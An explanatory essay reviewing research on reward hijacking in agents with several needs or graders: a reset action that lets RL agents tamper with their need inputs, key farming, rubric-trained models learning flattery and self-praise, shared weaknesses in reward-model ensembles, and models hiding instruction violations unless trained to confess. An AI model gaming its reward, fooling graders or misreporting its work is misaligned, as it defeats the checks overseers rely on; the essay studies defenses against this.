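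The agent also needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object sets the second to zero, and opening a door sets the third to zero. The reward for meeting needs follows Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic formula, with the total drive $D$ equal to the sum of the squared needs. The training system adds this reward to the task reward, so the learning algorithm receives one number.

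Metoyer then let some agents reset their needs. For these agents, one of the seven available actions, which normally does nothing, set all three needs to zero in a single step. This is a hijack by false inputs, because the reward function still works correctly but its inputs are need values that the agent has altered. The action does not change the task reward.

At the start, the drive is $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, so pressing the reset immediately gives a reward of 0.75. Pressing it repeatedly doesn't add to this. If the needs grow by 1/40 per step, they are back at 0.5 after 20 steps, and the agent has lost 0.75 in the meantime because a rising drive counts as negative reward. A second press only returns what it lost. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the need rewards add up to

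$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

Every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Discounting can't raise the cap, because each of these drives is subtracted one step before it is added, which gives the subtraction slightly more weight.

An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore get at most 0.75, however it uses the reset. Metoyer worked out the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts of the DoorKey room, and these solutions took between 9 and 26 steps. On every layout, an agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then walked to the goal would get a discounted total of at least 1.46. In Aslanides's maze, by contrast, going straight to the tile that faked the reward gave the agent the most reward.

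Each run trained an agent for two million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO can rescale its learning signals within each small batch of experience, and Metoyer tried it with and without this normalisation. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without the reset |
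|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents with the reset solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, where the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, none of the 20 agents with the reset succeeded, while all 20 without it did. Metoyer had expected about 6 of the 20 agents with the reset to succeed.

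### Why the agents failed

The trained agents pressed the reset on about 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, and otherwise wandered almost at random. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents therefore behaved quite differently from rats that press a lever until they starve. They picked up the key in most DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected more than 90% of the reward that the needs could give.

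Most of the agents also never learned the task, rather than learning it and then abandoning it. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, usually early in training. But 77 of those 79 failed in the end, and only 7 of the 77 had begun to reach the goal with any regularity before they declined. Metoyer's summary is that the algorithm "fails to learn the task".

Part of the reason may be that the needs had been acting as hints. When the need to pick things up is at 0.5, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25, which steers the agent towards the door. If needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent resets them every 16 steps or so, this need never rises above about 0.1. Picking up the key then gives a reward of at most 0.01, so the hint almost disappears.

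Losing the hints can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reset did more than cancel the benefit of having needs. With normalisation, agents without needs, which learned from the task reward alone, solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset at the slower growth rate solved it in 1. Agents with only the task reward also solved the ball task in every run. Metoyer suggests that the small, frequent rewards for relief outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal in determining which actions the algorithm reinforced. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

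The reset resembles the quick hijack in the five-channel model, which left the agent free to do other things, and the intact task reward that competed with it was worth more than all the needs together. So the arithmetic correctly identifies what would earn the most reward, but these agents didn't behave that way. Competing rewards help only if the agent learns how to get them, and an easy hijack can interfere with that learning.

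The effect is large and appears in both tasks, but both are toy worlds, and the work is a preprint by one author. Metoyer used a single configuration of PPO, including a setting that encourages random behaviour. This setting could matter a lot because the failed agents stayed close to random. Metoyer registered predictions before most of the experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were unsupported. The prediction that the reset would displace the task held up, but several of the explanations for the agents' behaviour did not. Metoyer calculated after the experiments that the best policy still solves the task, but this result follows from the rules of the environment, not from the data.

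### What a price on tampering did

Metoyer repeated the DoorKey experiment with a small charge for each press of the reset, using the slower growth rate and normalisation.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

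A penalty of 0.1 per press is small compared with the 0.75 reward for the first press, but it accumulates. An agent that acted at random for a full episode would press about 91 times and lose about 9, while it could gain at most 0.75 from meeting its needs. With a penalty of 0.01, the typical trained agent pressed 27 times an episode and lost only 0.27, so it still gained more than it lost.

Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing the reset at a penalty of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 would solve the task. But all 20 solved it, including 7 that still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average. They learned more slowly than agents without a reset, with an average success rate of 60% over the whole of training, compared with 90%.

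The penalty worked partly because it was subtracted from the task reward, while the reset affected only the needs. If the reset had also erased the penalty, the agent could have reset its needs without losing any reward. Someone also has to detect tampering to penalize it. This is trivial in a grid where tampering is a single labelled action, but when a language model finds an unexpected way to fool a test, no label identifies it as tampering.

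### Agents that met one need and neglected two

Agents without a reset could still exploit a need by dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer calls this farming, and it resembles the behaviour of the boat that circled to collect items. Farming was more common when the needs grew faster. With normalisation on, none of 20 DoorKey agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30.

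This is the closest the experiment comes to hijacking one drive among several. In agents trained with needs that grew by 1/20 per step, the need to pick things up stayed low, at 0.10 to 0.33 on average. The need for new views was 0.90 or more, and the need to open doors was at its maximum of 1. The agents stayed with the key even though these other needs were neglected. Farming left them with negative total rewards, while a route to the goal would have given them a positive total on every layout that Metoyer checked.

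The form of the reward helps explain why neglect had so little effect. In the five-channel model, each extra day of neglect reduced the agent's reward by more than the day before. In Metoyer's design, a need stops growing at 1, and the agent loses reward only while a need is rising. Once the need to open doors reaches its maximum, the agent can ignore it for another 500 steps without further penalty. The agent does miss a reward of 1 for opening the door, far more than it gets for picking the key up again, but it can only learn this by trying the door. A penalty at every step for each unmet need would be closer to how hunger works, because a starving animal still feels hungry after its hunger stops rising.

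Metoyer first suspected that agents began farming because they hadn't yet found the goal. To test this, Metoyer started some agents near the goal during the first part of training so they would find it early. Ten of 20 still ended up farming, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

Farming was not universal. In the task with the ball, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, then stopped, and all of them solved the task. In DoorKey with normalisation off, no agent with homeostatic needs farmed, but all 20 agents that received a fixed bonus for every event did. They picked up the key about 297 times an episode and collected a bonus of about 77, roughly a hundred times the cap on the homeostatic reward. Satiation therefore seems to have removed much of the incentive to farm, although it didn't reliably stop agents from getting stuck.

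### A separate learner for each need

Metoyer's agents added up their rewards before learning from them. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent does better if it learns about each need separately, much as animals do in the Reward Bases model.

The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It had an internal level for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell slightly at every step. Staying beside one resource would raise that resource's level while the other three fell. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

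One version had a single learner, which received the reduction in total drive as its reward. The other had four learners, one for each need. Each learner estimated how much every possible move would help with its own need. The agent added up the four estimates for each move and took the one with the highest total. Each version had roughly 1.1 million adjustable parameters.

The agent with four learners reached stable levels sooner. It also needed almost no deliberate exploration, while the single learner did best after a long initial period of random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the learners explore for each other. When the agent goes to food because of hunger, the learner responsible for thirst also learns what is in that part of the grid.

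Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed the level of one of the four needs at 20, far above its set point and higher than the agents had ever experienced. The agent with four learners kept the other three needs close to their set points. In the agent with one learner, the other three drifted away and didn't clearly recover.

This looks like evidence that separate learning protects an agent when one channel goes wrong, but the reward formula may be responsible for some of the difference. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of each deviation raised to the fourth power. Suppose one of the three working needs is off by 1 and the other two are at their set points. If the fourth level is also at its set point, correcting the deviation lowers the drive from 1 to 0. If the fourth level is stuck at 20, its deviation is 15, and the same correction changes the drive by only

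$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002.$$

If the stuck level remained in the formula, the single learner would have received almost no reward for meeting its other needs. The four separate learners each had their own drive, so their rewards would not have changed. An ordinary sum of separate drives would have protected the single learner in the same way. Letting one need weaken others is therefore risky, because one false reading of extreme need could nearly eliminate the reward for meeting the others.

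The stuck level was also a fault that gave no reward whatever the agent did, whereas a hijacked channel offers a great deal of reward. Separate predictions do not protect against that if the agent simply adds them up. To resist a strong hijack, the agent would need a different rule for combining them. Dulberg and colleagues mention one possibility for future work, an additional learner that adjusts each drive's weight as circumstances change.

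A later paper from Princeton, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to more environments and larger numbers of needs. It reports that agents with separate learners coped better with changing surroundings and kept their needs balanced as the number of needs rose. It attributes this to better exploration and to each learner representing its own need efficiently. These are good reasons to build an agent with separate learners, but they are about how well it meets real needs, which is different from resisting a fake reward.

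### Language models with two needs

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes grid worlds that test whether agents respect limits on what they want. An agent can eat, drink, collect coins, avoid predators and share resources with other agents. Eating too little or too much lowers its score. In one world, the agent must keep its food and drink within bounds while collecting gold, which has no upper limit. The environment records each score separately, so researchers can see when an agent collects plenty of gold but drinks too little.

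Pihlakas argues that agents should not be able to game these environments, because excess in one objective doesn't make up for a shortage in another. This argument is about which behaviour scores best. Metoyer's agents also had bounded needs, and their best policy was to do the task, so a well-designed score doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave in the way that scores best.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) turned some of these ideas into text-only tests for language models. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024 that are far behind current ones. Each test had ten episodes of 100 steps. At each step, the model was given its current levels and rewards, along with the full history of the episode, and replied with the amounts to consume. The models received no training on the task, so any change in their behaviour came from the text they had been given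 so far.

Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one level near a target, but when they had to manage two independent levels, they sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one episode, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to 100 for about 40 steps, then began to consume more and more of the second resource, and that level ended 227 above its target. In another, its requests for the second resource grew by five at a time until they reached 325 units in one step, when the level was almost 11,000 above its target.

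The model wasn't chasing reward. The rules gave 1 point per unit consumed and, once the level was outside a small band, took away 10 points for every unit above the target. The request for 325 units therefore earned 325 points for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000, and the model continued even though it could read both numbers.

In a second test, the models had to divide 10 units at each step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one episode, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first but soon began giving all 10 to the first goal and continued until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. Hinting to the models that they needed to balance the goals improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

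Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier answers, which fits a sequence that rises by exactly five each time. They may also have fallen back on a general habit of maximising, perhaps because training usually adds rewards together. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also gave the models no way to hijack their reward, and the published examples don't show how often the failures occurred. It does show that separate reward readings don't help an agent that stops responding to them. Adding a second need even made these models worse at handling a kind of need they could manage on its own.

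### Graders that make the same mistakes

Training a language model against several graders is a more practical use of multiple rewards. An early version was the ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same preferences and used a larger model as a stand-in for true human judgement. When training relied on one reward model, its score kept rising after the larger model's score had begun to fall. Using the lowest score in the group reduced this problem, and almost removed it when the system simply generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one.

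Using the lowest score helps when graders make different mistakes. Suppose five graders score three answers, and each score matches the answer's true quality unless something causes an error.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer that fools one grader badly | 3 | 18, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Answer that fools every grader slightly | 3 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |

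Averaging the scores ranks both bad answers above the honest one. Using the lowest score ranks the answer that fools one grader below the honest one, but still ranks the answer that fools all five above it. A penalty for disagreement wouldn't lower that answer's score, because all five graders agree on it. Adding a sixth grader with the same weakness wouldn't help either.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models often share weaknesses because they start from the same language model and learn from the same human preferences. Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in their final training. But even the separately pretrained ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their members sometimes made similar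 errors. For example, if people in the training data tend to prefer lists, every reward model can learn to overrate them, and the language model then produces lists whether or not they suit the question.

Another approach from the same year limits each reward instead of adding more graders. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) worked with a reward made of several parts, each of which was a useful guide to quality up to a certain point and misleading beyond it. They set a threshold for each part and adjusted the weights during training to keep the model from pushing past it. This resembles satiation, because the model stops trying to increase a part once it reaches its threshold. Setting the thresholds requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and the right threshold for one part can shift when that part is correlated with another.

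Current training with rubrics has the same problems, since one language model often judges every criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that their model learned to open its answers with flattery and to praise its own work. They added a rubric to detect this kind of hacking, and an answer that failed it lost its points on the other criteria. They also gave less credit for further improvement on a criterion once an answer had scored well enough on it.

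Success on other criteria can't outweigh a veto, just as it can't make up for missing a threshold. A similar rule, giving the easier rewards only to correct answers, helped Verma's search model and Liu and colleagues' length experiments. But all these rules depend on at least one grader that the model can't fool. If the model gets past the grader with the veto, or past the test of correctness, the other rewards become available again.

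### A reward that doesn't affect the others

Most of these methods combine several scores for one answer. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) instead keeps two rewards separate. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and reports whether it followed them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer.

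Separating the rewards changes a model's incentive to confess. Suppose a model fakes its way past a test and gets a reward of 1, and an honest confession is worth 0.5. If confessing cancelled the first reward, the model would end up with 0.5 by confessing and 1 by lying. With separate rewards, it keeps the 1 either way and gets the extra 0.5 only if it tells the truth. Capturing the first reward therefore doesn't create a reason to corrupt the second.

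OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This is encouraging, but a confession only exposes a hijack. The model still gets its reward for the faked test, and confessing doesn't train it to do the work properly. Developers have to use what they learn to repair the test. If they instead punished answers because of what the confessions revealed, training would again favour lying. A model could also exploit the grader of confessions by learning to write confessions that sound honest but are incomplete.

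Of the features in these experiments, a penalty for tampering has the clearest support, because it restored performance on Metoyer's task in every run without a change in the number of needs. Limits reduced the reward available from a hijack but didn't ensure that agents learned to do anything better. Independence between rewards also matters, because a penalty fails if the hijack can cancel it, and a veto fails if the same trick fools the grader that holds it. Adding rewards helps to the extent that it provides one that the hijack can't reach and that has enough influence to change what the agent learns.
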